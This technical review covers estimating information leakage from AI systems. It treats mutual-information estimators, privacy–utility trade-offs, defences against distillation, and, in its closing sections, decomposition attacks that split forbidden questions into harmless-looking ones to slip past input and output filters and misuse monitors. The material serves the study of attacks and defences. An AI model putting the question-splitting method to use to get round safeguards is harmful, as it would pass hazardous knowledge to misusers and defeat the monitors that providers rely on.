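where the result is in nats. The best possible critic gives each pair the score ln[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], which makes the two sides equal. For the channel whose answers match a secret bit 60% of the time, that means ln 1.2 for a match and ln 0.8 for a mismatch. The first average is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201. Shuffled pairs match half the time, so the second average is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The result is 0.0201 nats, or the familiar 0.029 bits. A cruder critic that scores matches 0.2 and mismatches 0 gives 0.022 bits. If it scores matches 1, the bound is negative, which is true but useless.

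NWJ, which takes its name from Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces the logarithm with something easier to average over small batches:

I(X;Y) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − (average of e^f over shuffled pairs) + 1

For a given critic this never exceeds the MINE bound, because ln z ≤ z − 1.

InfoNCE works like a multiple-choice test. The critic scores one answer against k candidate secrets, of which one is the true secret, and the estimate is the average of

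ln[e^f(true) / (average of e^f over all k candidates)]

The true secret is one of the k candidates, so the denominator is at least e^f(true)/k and the estimate cannot exceed ln k nats. With a batch of 32, the InfoNCE estimate is at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If a chatbot completely leaked a random two-digit number, the estimate would fall short of the true 6.64 bits, however good the critic was.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) compares these estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. The batch size is 128, so InfoNCE cannot estimate more than 4.85 nats.

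| True value (nats) | InfoNCE | NWJ | MINE | Difference of entropies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 1.99 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.25 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 50.46 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

These are best-case results, because the researchers tuned every estimator's settings to match the known answer as closely as possible. The last column shows their own method, which estimates H(X) and H(X|Y) separately and subtracts the second from the first. It was by far the most accurate, but because it subtracts one upper bound from another, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. On shuffled pairs of news articles, where the true value should be about zero, it gave −2.4 bits.

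### How much a sample can certify

MINE and NWJ have no fixed ceiling, but their large values are unreliable. Suppose a chatbot prints its random 128-bit key, and a critic gives a pair the score F if the answer equals the key and 0 otherwise. True pairs always match, so the first average in MINE's formula is F. Shuffled pairs in any realistic sample never match, so the second term is zero and the estimate equals F, which training can raise to a thousand bits. The exact formula includes the 2⁻¹²⁸ probability that a shuffled pair matches, and multiplying that by e^F keeps the bound below 128 bits. The MINE paper included a proof that a manageable number of samples is enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in it.

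They also proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method uses N samples to produce a number that is, with 99% probability, a true lower bound on mutual information, whatever the distribution of secrets and answers. If N is at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits) with probability 96% or more. Certifying B bits therefore takes about 2^((B − 7.2)/2) samples. A million samples can certify at most 47 bits, and certifying the leak of a 128-bit key would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples.

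The proof relies on a sample without repeats revealing little about how many values are possible. If someone draws 1,000 keys at random from a pool of 100 million, all of them are different 99.5% of the time. If the pool has 2¹²⁸ keys instead, all 1,000 are almost always different. Such a sample doesn't distinguish the two pools, so nobody can use it to certify more than log₂ 100,000,000 ≈ 27 bits.

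An auditor who planted the keys can do far better, because they know the distribution they drew them from. H(X) is then exactly 128 bits, and only H(X|Y) needs estimating. For any decoder that assigns probabilities q(x|y) to the possible keys, the average of −log₂ q(x|y) for the true key is an upper bound on H(X|Y). With confidence 1 − δ, the average over N fresh samples is within M√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of its long-run value, where M is the largest value a single sample can contribute.

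For example, a decoder could put half its probability on the key it finds in the answer and spread the rest evenly over all 2¹²⁸ keys. Each correct reading then contributes 1 bit to the average, and M is 129 bits. If the decoder reads 1,000 fresh answers correctly, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 + 6.6 = 7.6 bits with 99% confidence, so the auditor can certify a leak of at least 120 bits. Fairoze and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to estimate leakage for two-digit numbers.

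Kaneko and Baldwin ran MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE with the same critic design and a batch size of 32, and kept the largest of the three estimates. They call this choice conservative and say that it preserves the lower bound. That would be true of three exact lower bounds, but the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If three independent estimates are each right on average with a standard error of 0.1 bits, the largest is 0.085 bits too high on average. Theirs share the same data, which probably reduces the bias. (InfoNCE's 5-bit ceiling does no harm here, because the success flag they measured carries at most 1 bit.)

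Overestimating leakage is cautious when a defender is setting a limit on questions, but it makes a test of Kaneko and Baldwin's formula more lenient. A higher leakage estimate lowers the formula's minimum number of questions for an attack, so real attacks are less likely to contradict it.

### When two estimators disagree

Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, checked MINE against KSG, a nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information. For each sampled pair, KSG finds the distance to the k-th nearest pair. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance when it compares only the first members of the pairs (n₁), and how many when it compares only the second members (n₂). If the two members are closely related, both counts are small. The estimate is

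ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)]

where N is the number of samples and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The table gives some of Tai's results on artificial data, in nats.

| True value | MINE | MINE on shuffled pairs | KSG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 1.01 | 1.17 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
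| 1.53 | 1.76 | 0.38 | 1.31 |

MINE is supposed to give a lower bound, but its estimate is above the true value in every row. Its estimate is also 0.38 nats, more than half a bit, for shuffled pairs, which are independent. Tai trained the critic on the whole sample at once, so the critic may have partly memorised the pairs. An auditor who ran MINE without the shuffled control could report a leak where there is none.

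Tai then applied both estimators to models that write code. For each of 164 programming tasks, each model wrote one program from the original prompt and another, independently, from a reworded version. By the data processing inequality, the two programs cannot share more information than the two prompts do. But when the rewording replaced words with synonyms, MINE's estimates for CodeLlama 7B were 13.70 nats for the programs and 12.41 for the prompts, which appears to violate the inequality. KSG's estimates were nearly equal, at 3.66 and 3.60 nats.

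The inequality holds, but Tai's estimates came from eight-number summaries of the prompts and programs, and a summary of a prompt may carry less information than the prompt. Tai therefore uses the estimates to rank cases, not as amounts of information. Even valid lower bounds can rank two cases in the wrong order if one bound falls further below its true value than the other.

The near-tie offers limited reassurance because KSG also has a ceiling. If two quantities are both far above it, their KSG estimates will be nearly equal whichever is larger. Barring ties in distance, one of the two counts is at least k and the other at least k − 1, so the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1). With 164 tasks and three neighbours, that is 3.84 nats. Both synonym estimates are within 0.25 nats of this ceiling, and two of Tai's other measurements are exactly 3.84. In a run with 50 tasks, the MINE estimate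 of the information shared by two programs was 22.7 nats, while the KSG estimate was 2.65, which is KSG's ceiling for 50 samples.

### Audits of language models

Fairoze and colleagues gave their decoders only sampled text, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what someone with access to the model's internals could extract. Only the model's provider could observe the queries that their attacker uses to learn the channel.

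*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares a model before and after its developer tries to make it forget some data, and estimates how much information about the data remains in its internal representations. The paper acknowledges that its estimates are lower bounds and calls this a practical strength for auditing. That is right for an auditor who wants to show that the forgetting failed, but a low estimate doesn't help a developer show that it succeeded, because the estimator may have missed some of the remaining information.

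In audits of training data, the documents themselves may also contain clues about whether they were used for training. *Leak It* (2026) tested methods for guessing from a model's sampled answers whether a document was in its training data. A baseline that never queried the model matched or outperformed all of them. Accuracy counts as leakage only if it exceeds what someone could achieve without the model. The paper recommends reporting which individual documents an attacker can extract word for word. In its tests on small open models, this extraction occurred mainly in code but also in prose.

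*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) looks for training data in a model by measuring how added context changes its most probable output. On 19 open-weight models, this approach matched a simpler text-only audit while using a third of the queries, and performed almost as well as a method that needs token probabilities.

### Where upper bounds come from

A successful audit gives a lower bound on how much a system leaks. To promise safety, a defender needs an upper bound, which a failed attack doesn't provide. Cherubin and colleagues note that when outputs are continuous, such as response times, no method can give a confidence interval for the best attacker's success rate without further assumptions. Upper bounds therefore require some knowledge of the system beyond its answers.

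The simplest upper limit on leakage comes from counting the possible outputs, as in the previous section. Tai applies it to programs of up to 648 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,016, which can carry at most 6,722 nats, or about 9,700 bits. Compressing the programs with gzip gives a tighter limit of about 2,500 bits, because a text cannot leak more than its entropy, and the average length of losslessly compressed text is at least that entropy. The count holds whatever the attacker asks, but the gzip figure holds only for texts like the ones Tai compressed, and an attacker can ask a chatbot for something less predictable.

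A defender can also put an upper bound on leakage by adding noise. Suppose a service answers only yes or no, and its operator uses an independent random number generator to flip each answer with 40% probability. By the data processing inequality, each answer leaks at most 0.029 bits, whatever the model does.

If the secret has only a few possible values, a developer who can read the model's token probabilities can also estimate H(X|Y) without a critic or a decoder. For a secret bit, the developer samples answers to a question under each value of the bit and computes the probability of each answer under both values. Bayes' rule then gives the exact posterior for each sampled answer, and the average entropy of these posteriors is the estimate. With 10,000 answers and 99% confidence, the error is at most 0.016 bits in either direction, so the estimate provides both an upper and a lower bound.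 These bounds apply only to the tested question and the assumed prior, and an attacker could ask a different question.

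## When protection must cost usefulness

A service that flips 40% of its yes/no answers at random leaks at most 0.029 bits per answer, but it also misinforms its honest customers 40% of the time. Other protection doesn't reduce usefulness, such as when an assistant never mentions a password its customers didn't ask about. To tell these situations apart, a defender needs to know the least leakage possible at a given level of usefulness.

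Let X be the secret, U the information customers want, and Z what the system releases. A procedure, possibly a random one, turns U into Z without looking at X. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, measure both usefulness and leakage by mutual information. Their privacy funnel is

F(r) = min over p(z|u) of I(X;Z), subject to I(U;Z) ≥ r

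The funnel F(r) is the least that any procedure can leak about X while releasing at least r bits about U. If F(r) is zero, some procedure releases that much about U and leaks nothing about X.

The information bottleneck, an older problem from data compression, uses the same two quantities the other way round:

min over p(z|u) of I(U;Z), subject to I(X;Z) ≥ c

In the bottleneck, X is the part worth keeping. For example, if U is a photograph and X is the object it shows, the aim is to find the shortest summary Z that still identifies the object. The funnel does the opposite, keeping information about U and discarding information about X.

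*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) shows that the funnel and the bottleneck are two edges of the same region. Each possible procedure is a point in this region, with its use I(U;Z) on the horizontal axis and its leakage I(X;Z) on the vertical axis. The region is convex because a system can choose between two procedures at random and announce its choice, and adjusting the odds lets it reach any point on the line between them. The funnel is the lower edge, the least a procedure can leak at a given level of use, and the bottleneck is the upper edge, the most it can leak at that level.

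Two simple bounds hold for any secret and any useful information:

max(r − H(U|X), 0) ≤ F(r) ≤ r × I(X;U)/H(U)

The upper bound comes from releasing U in full some of the time and nothing the rest of the time, which reduces usefulness and leakage in the same proportion. The lower bound follows from I(X;Z) = I(U;Z) − I(U;Z|X), because the last term is at most H(U|X), the uncertainty about U that remains once the secret is known. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) proves both bounds and gives an example that reaches each.

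### Free protection and bit-for-bit leakage

Suppose a shop's assistant holds a customer's delivery slot, which is one of 16 equally likely times, and a secret discount band, which is one of four and is independent of the slot. The customer wants to know the slot. Since I(X;U) is zero, the upper bound is also zero, and the assistant can release all 4 bits about the slot without leaking anything about the discount band.

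*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* analyzes a slightly different version, in which U is the whole record, including the secret. In the shop example, U then has 6 bits. The assistant can still release 4 of them without leaking anything, but each further bit it releases leaks one bit of the secret. An assistant that has to release 5 bits about the record must therefore leak 1, for instance by revealing the discount band half the time. This trade-off exists only because revealing the secret counts as useful. A defender who scores a system by how faithfully it reproduces its records can therefore find a conflict between usefulness and protection that no customer would notice.

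At the other extreme, the useful information is the secret. A customer who asks whether a chatbot has instructions to favour its company's products wants the same bit that the company is hiding. Then I(X;Z) and I(U;Z) are equal, and F(r) = r. F(r) = r also holds whenever the secret determines the useful information, even if the secret contains more. For example, if the secret is someone's exact salary and the useful information is their tax band, H(U|X) is zero and both bounds equal r. Noise and filters can change how much the system gives away, but each bit of useful information still reveals at least one bit of the secret.

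### A case in between

Half of a clinic's patients see its psychiatrist. Of the psychiatrist's patients, 90% have morning appointments, compared with 10% of the other patients. A relative phones the clinic's AI assistant to ask whether a patient's appointment is in the morning or the afternoon. The useful information U is the answer, one bit whose two values are equally likely, and the secret X is whether the patient sees the psychiatrist. A truthful answer leaks 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits about X, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability p.

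Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, solve this case exactly. If the useful bit is balanced and related to the secret symmetrically, the least possible leakage is proportional to use:

F(r) = r × I(X;U) = 0.531 × r

The clinic can halve the leakage only by making its answers half as useful. The best procedure is to tell the truth with probability 1/2 and otherwise refuse to answer. This releases 0.5 bits about the time and leaks 0.266 bits.

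Giving the wrong time in 11% of answers also releases 0.5 bits, but leaks 0.303 bits. That is the upper edge of the region, so random errors leak the most of any way to release half a bit here. Every procedure that releases half a bit leaks between 0.266 and 0.303 bits, so the clinic can gain little from a cleverer one, because the link between psychiatry and mornings largely determines the leakage.

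| Procedure | Use | Caller guesses the time correctly | Leakage | Caller guesses the secret correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always truthful | 1 bit | 100% | 0.531 bits | 90% |
| Truthful half the time, otherwise refuses | 0.5 bits | 75% | 0.266 bits | 70% |
| Wrong 11% of the time | 0.5 bits | 89% | 0.303 bits | 81% |
| Wrong 25% of the time | 0.19 bits | 75% | 0.119 bits | 70% |

The ranking depends on how the clinic measures usefulness. If both procedures give callers the same number of bits about the appointment time, refusing leaks less than making errors. If the clinic instead requires callers to guess the appointment time correctly in 75% of cases, errors leak 0.119 bits and refusals leak 0.266. If it also measures leakage by guessing, callers guess the secret correctly in 70% of cases under either procedure. Under that measure, any procedure that uses only the appointment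 time raises accuracy about the secret by 8 percentage points for every 10 points it raises accuracy about the time above the 50% from blind guessing.

Asoodeh and Calmon argue that mutual information suits a long run of independent samples, and that a guessing measure is more informative about a single release. Makhdoumi and colleagues defend mutual information with a theorem that covers other attackers. If an attacker's loss can never exceed L, seeing Z reduces the expected loss by at most 2√2 × L × √I(X;Z), with the information in nats. This limit is loose. For an answer that matches a secret bit 60% of the time, it allows the attacker's accuracy to rise by 40 percentage points, but the true rise is 10.

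### When coarser answers are free

Now suppose the clinic also opens in the evening. A third of appointments fall in each part of the day, and psychiatric patients have 90% of the morning appointments, 10% of the afternoon ones and half of the evening ones. A full answer provides 1.585 bits about the time and leaks 0.354 bits about whether the patient sees the psychiatrist. If the assistant instead says only whether the appointment is in the evening, it leaks nothing, because psychiatric patients have half of the evening appointments and half of the morning and afternoon appointments combined. This answer still provides 0.918 bits about the time.

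Asoodeh and Calmon give a general condition for such free answers. Each value of U has a vector of the probabilities of the secret's values given that value of U. Some information about U is free exactly when these vectors are linearly dependent. (The theorem is printed with "independent", but their deductions from it require "dependent".) The vectors are always dependent if U has more possible values than the secret. If U has only two values, as in the clinic without evening hours, no information about U is free unless U and the secret are unrelated.

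The algorithm that Makhdoumi and colleagues propose would find the evening answer. It starts by releasing U in full. At each step it merges the two outputs whose merger cuts leakage most while keeping use at or above r. In the clinic, merging "morning" with "afternoon" removes all 0.354 bits of leakage in one step. Because the funnel is not a convex problem, the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than any nearby solution but not the best overall.

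Releasing many independent records jointly can also leak less per record than the best procedure for releasing one, as in an example Asoodeh and Calmon point to. The bottleneck has no such advantage, because its best solution for many records repeats the best solution for one.

All of these results assume that the procedure has access to U but not to the secret. A filter with access to the secret can leak far more than the unfiltered answers, as an earlier example showed, but it can also leak less. In the clinic with only mornings and afternoons, suppose the assistant has the patient's file. It always states the appointment time if that time is unusual for that kind of patient. If the time is usual, it states it one time in nine and otherwise refuses. Callers get a truthful answer 20% of the time, and each response, including a refusal, is as likely for psychiatric patients as for others.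 The use is 0.2 bits and the leakage is zero, while a procedure without the file would leak at least 0.106 bits for the same use.

This works only if the clinic knows the 90% and 10% accurately and makes one random choice per patient. If it made a new random choice for every call, someone who phoned repeatedly about the same patient would learn from the refusals that the appointment is at the usual time. The caller would soon hear the time as well, and the two facts together reveal the secret.

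### Copying a model by training on its outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. US and Chinese companies are in dispute over the technique, and OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using it on OpenAI's models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models.

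The student can learn from the teacher's text or from its logits, the scores that the teacher gives to every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. Logits contain more information because they also show how likely the teacher was to choose each alternative. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for services that reveal logits.

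In their notation, X is now the text the model has read so far instead of the secret, Y is the correct next token, and Z is the list of scores. They measure what helps a copier by the conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y), which is how much the scores reveal about the text to someone who already knows the correct token.

For example, "The sky is" and "Her eyes are" might both have "blue" as the correct next word, but the teacher's scores might put "clear" second for the sky and "brown" second for the eyes. These runners-up teach the student something about skies and eyes that "blue" alone would not. The scores reveal which text the teacher read, so if the two texts are equally likely, I(X;Z|Y) is 1 bit. If the service returned only the correct token, I(X;Z|Y) would be zero, and distillation would become ordinary training on correct answers.

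Since the scores depend on the correct token only through the text, the chain rule gives

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

The defence is therefore designed to make the scores carry less information about the text and more about the correct token. This is a form of the information bottleneck, with the correct token as the relevant variable.

The service leaves the teacher unchanged and multiplies its scores by a matrix before releasing them. A full matrix for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 10 billion entries, so Fang and colleagues use the identity matrix, which alone would leave the scores unchanged, plus the product of two thin matrices. At the thickness they chose, the thin matrices would have 6.4 million entries.

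Nobody can compute I(X;Z) directly for texts and scores this large, so the training uses a stand-in student. It compares the direction the student's parameters would move if it learned from the original scores with the direction they would move if it learned from the altered ones. One part of the training objective rewards keeping the correct token's score high, and the other rewards making the two directions differ. By the end of training, the angle between them was about 101 degrees, so the altered scores moved the student's parameters roughly perpendicular to the original direction and slightly against it.

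The researchers then distilled five students from two teachers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four distillation methods. They tested all five on school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU), and the three Qwen students on harder mathematics (MATH-500). In all 52 comparisons, the student did worse when distilled using the altered scores. The largest drop was on school mathematics, where one method's 1.5-billion-parameter student fell from 62.9% to 51.0%. The effect was weaker on general knowledge, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its short multiple-choice answers, where errors have less chance to accumulate.

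The table shows results for the standard distillation method. All the students also trained on the correct solutions that came with the data, so the third column shows what they could achieve without the teacher's scores.

| Qwen2.5 student | Test | Correct solutions only | With original scores | With altered scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 31.8% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
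| 0.5B | MATH-500 | 20.8% | 23.4% | 18.4% |
| 3B | GSM8K | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 58.8% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| 0.5B | GSM8K | 36.5% | 38.1% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, the teacher's own accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, while the largest student lost 6.8 points. But a copier who notices that the altered scores do harm can ignore them and train on the correct solutions alone. The largest student would then lose only the 1.4 points that the original scores had added, which is less than the 3.4 points the teacher lost. With 500 questions, differences of this size could be chance. On school mathematics, the largest student still did 3.3 points better with the altered scores than without any.

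The information-theoretic explanation is weaker than the experimental results. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the scores by a matrix cannot increase I(X;Z|Y), and conclude that such transformations always help. But the theorem also allows the information to stay the same, which happens whenever the matrix is invertible. An identity matrix plus a product of two thin matrices is almost always invertible, so a copier who worked out the matrix could recover the original scores exactly. The students probably did worse because the altered scores misled them, not because the scores contained less information.

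I(X;Z|Y) is also an odd measure of what a copier gains, because the copier chose the text and already knows it. If the service replaced the runners-up with an arbitrary serial number for each text, that number would identify the text perfectly. I(X;Z|Y) would still be 1 bit, but a student would learn nothing about skies or eyes. The copier lacks knowledge of the teacher. With the teacher's parameters as the secret, the leakage would be the information that the scores carry about those parameters once the text is known.

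### A limit that is only two limits added together

Some published trade-offs do not relate their two quantities at all. Tai's study of models that write code, discussed earlier for its estimates of mutual information, contains an example. Call the original prompt p and the reworded one p′, and the programs that a model writes from them c and c′. Tai calls the information that c shares with a reference solution s the model's capacity, and the information that c and c′ share its retention. The theorem is

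I(c;s) + I(c;c′) ≤ H(s) + I(p;p′)

The theorem is the sum of two separate inequalities. A program cannot share more information with the reference solution than the solution contains, so I(c;s) ≤ H(s), and the data processing inequality again gives I(c;c′) ≤ I(p;p′). Neither inequality limits the other quantity, so the theorem does not imply that a model with more capacity must have less retention. Tai's analysis suggests this tradeoff because it treats the right-hand side as a budget and calculates how much of it each model uses.

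Capacity and retention can reach their maximum together. Suppose there are eight equally likely tasks, each with a different reference solution, and the reworded prompt keeps the task but varies the wording independently. Then H(s) and I(p;p′) are both 3 bits. A model that always writes the reference solution has 3 bits each of capacity and retention, which uses the whole budget of 6 bits. A model that writes the same program for every prompt scores zero on both.

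Tai's defence is partly that the sum serves as a check on the estimates. In six individual runs, capacity and retention together came to between 27% and 92% of the limit, and Tai says that the remaining gap is not evidence that real models could reach it. The paper's main argument relies on a second inequality, which does relate its terms. Suppose a filter rewrites prompts before the model sees them, perhaps by removing comments, and call the filtered versions of the two prompts A and B. If C is some fact about the task, then

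I(A;B) ≥ H(C) − H(C|A) − H(C|B)

This is because A's information about C is at most I(A;B) + I(A;C|B), and the second term is at most H(C|B). If the filtered prompts A and B both still determine the task C, then H(C|B) is zero, so A and B must share all the information in C.

For the same 164 programming tasks, Tai took C to be the type and sign of the outputs in up to three worked examples from each prompt. C has an entropy of 2.19 nats. If someone can read C from both filtered prompts with an error rate of at most 10%, the prompts must share at least 0.84 nats (1.2 bits) of information. Tai presents this as an impossibility result for anyone who accepts a filter just because the model still passes its tests.

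Tai acknowledges that passing the tests is not enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also needs a separate check that C has survived. A filter that removed the worked examples lowered CodeLlama's pass rate by only 1.8 percentage points, but the error rate for reading C rose to 46% and the guaranteed minimum fell to zero.

It is also unclear whether the shared information is a leak. Any two prompts that describe the same task share that task, so a filter that preserves the task must preserve this shared information. This is the extreme case where the useful part and the supposed secret are identical. Tai answers that the total is deliberately conservative, since it includes both harmless task content and any trace of the rewording, and that another experiment separates the two.

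In that experiment, a classifier tried to tell which kind of rewording someone had applied to a prompt. It was right 79% of the time on unfiltered prompts for CodeLlama, against 25% by chance. Removing comments cut this signal by 51%, and a combination of filters cut it by 60%. The model's pass rate stayed at 36% in both cases. If the trace of the rewording is the secret, the filters hid more than half of it with no measured loss of usefulness.

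None of the 28 model and filter combinations that kept the pass rate within 5 percentage points met all of Tai's conditions, which include a fall in the estimated shared information. That estimate is unreliable. Removing comments from CodeLlama's prompts raised the estimate from 12.4 to 18.3 nats, although filtering two prompts cannot increase the information they share. Tai attributes such increases to the estimation method.

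### How to test a claimed trade-off

A claim that protection must reduce usefulness covers every possible system, so one counterexample can refute it. The counterexample can be artificial, but it must be as useful as possible while leaking as little as possible. The shop's assistant achieves both by stating only the delivery slot, so its owner faces no trade-off. The clinic with two appointment times cannot achieve both, because F(r) = 0.531 × r means that any procedure that sees only the time must leak more about the patient to release more about the time.

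A limit on the sum of two quantities adds information only if it is lower than the sum of their separate maxima. In the example with eight programming tasks, capacity and retention each have a maximum of 3 bits, so a real conflict would need a limit below 6 bits. The limit's meaning also depends on whether a defender wants each quantity to be high or low. If retention means that a model ignores irrelevant changes of wording, a defender wants it to be high, and a model that always writes the reference solution is ideal, but that same model is the worst case if shared information counts as a leak.

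A counterexample can also fail merely because the definition of usefulness includes the secret or the definition of leakage includes the task. The remedy is to measure usefulness only by what a legitimate user would miss if the secret disappeared.

Whether protection against distillation reduces usefulness depends on what customers need. If they read only the text, a provider can withhold the scores without making the service less useful. If they use the scores to judge how confident the model is, the provider could release one confidence figure for each answer, much as the clinic's assistant can say only whether an appointment is in the evening. The text is harder to protect, because a correct solution that helps a customer is also a training example for someone copying the model. Earlier defences tried to write text that would help readers but mislead models trained on it, and Fang and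 colleagues report that these defences made the text worse.

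## Dangerous knowledge assembled from harmless answers

A chatbot can refuse to explain how to commit a crime and still tell a criminal everything they need to commit it. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to scam elderly people. The chatbot refuses the direct question, but it will describe common scams, because people need to recognise them, and explain how to gain someone's trust.

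The paper distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the system to produce a forbidden output, and scores 1 if an answer is on the defender's forbidden list and 0 if it isn't. Most jailbreaks fit this description. An inferential adversary wants to become confident of a forbidden answer, whether or not any single output is forbidden. A filter that catches every forbidden output fully protects against a security adversary, but it may give no protection against an inferential one.

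### Counting only dangerous conclusions

Glukhov and colleagues score an inferential adversary by impermissible information leakage. If the attacker gives the forbidden answer probability p before the conversation and p′ afterwards, the leakage is

p′ × log₂(p′/p)

The logarithm alone would give a rise from 10% to 90% the same score as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, since both are ninefold (3.17 bits). Multiplying by the final probability gives 2.85 bits for the first rise, which leaves the attacker nearly sure, and 0.03 bits for the second, which leaves the attacker with almost no idea. If several answers are forbidden, the measure is the sum of this quantity over all of them.

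Mutual information counts what an attacker learns about every possible answer, including harmless ones. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers and only one is forbidden. A reply that convinces the attacker of a harmless answer removes 2 bits of uncertainty. Mutual information counts both bits, while impermissible leakage counts neither. Glukhov and colleagues prefer their measure, impermissible leakage, because a developer doesn't need to stop people from becoming confident of harmless things.

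### The original experiment

The first version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The researchers kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as unsafe. A small attacking model replaced each question with harmless-looking ones, put them to a larger model, and used the replies to choose an option. The larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, had filters on its inputs and outputs. The researchers compared this attack with an adapted version of PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewording a request until the target answers it.

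| Attacking model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Filter alarms per attack (biology, chemistry) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Split questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Split questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13, 0.58 |

For scale, going from an even guess among four options to certainty scores 2 when measured in bits, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. An attack typically took six exchanges, so even PAIR set off the filters in fewer than half of those exchanges. Splitting the questions leaked more in every row, but the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

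The 2025 version extended the test to 744 questions, including some on cybersecurity, with four target models and three attacking models. As before, splitting beat PAIR. It also worked against a target that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous material, even though this training had cut the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 82% to 44%. Presumably the harmless questions drew on ordinary knowledge that the model still had.

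The method has limits. Some of the attacking model's questions left out context that the target needed. Others asked for a single fact, which can't be broken into simpler questions, and in one published example the supposedly harmless question restated the forbidden one. Experts also had not judged the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a company's safeguards may be stricter than the experts were.

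### Newer models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) argues that WMDP is a poor test of misuse because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions. Splitting up a question that a model will answer anyway makes the result worse, so an attacker would ask the question directly unless the service had filters like those in the original experiment.

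To make a harder test, the researchers had a model write 4,800 variants of WMDP questions that were more dangerous than the originals. They kept only the variants that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused to answer, and several strong models without safety training answered identically. About 1% met all three criteria, including the 50 biology questions in the table.

| Target model | Correct when asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split questions |
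| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had the largest advantage on GPT-5, the hardest model to jailbreak. But the jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what the attacker learned, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and the attacker can always guess. The weak model that ran the attack scored close to chance on its own. If that means 25%, GPT-5's replies roughly doubled the attacker's chance of being right, a min-entropy leakage of about 1 bit out of a possible 2. The test also has only 50 questions, and its "correct" answers are the ones that the strong models agreed on. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these results are weak evidence about the latest systems.

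### Whether monitors notice

A single question gives a monitor little evidence of harm. Brown and colleagues measured detection with AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of both attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

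A monitor can do better by looking at everything one person has asked. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the specially trained Llama Guard. False alarms still increased sharply when harmful questions were a small share of a user's total.

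In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on AI agents that carry out tasks. Here the user splits up a harmful job instead of a question. Leakage doesn't measure the resulting harm, because it is an action rather than a belief. The best monitors separated harmful from harmless conversations with an AUC of about 0.95. When false alarms were limited to 10% of harmless conversations, most caught 78% to 96% of the harmful ones.

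A 10% false alarm rate is high for a public service. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 95% of those, only about one alarm in 1,050 is genuine.

The monitors were also bad at identifying when a conversation turned harmful. Pramod and colleagues marked a window from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that completes the job. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm inside this window in only 33–50% of harmful conversations. Most of the misses were early alarms. These matter less to a defender protecting knowledge, because an answer can't be taken back and because only 1 of the 21 early alarms the researchers inspected came before anything harmful had appeared.

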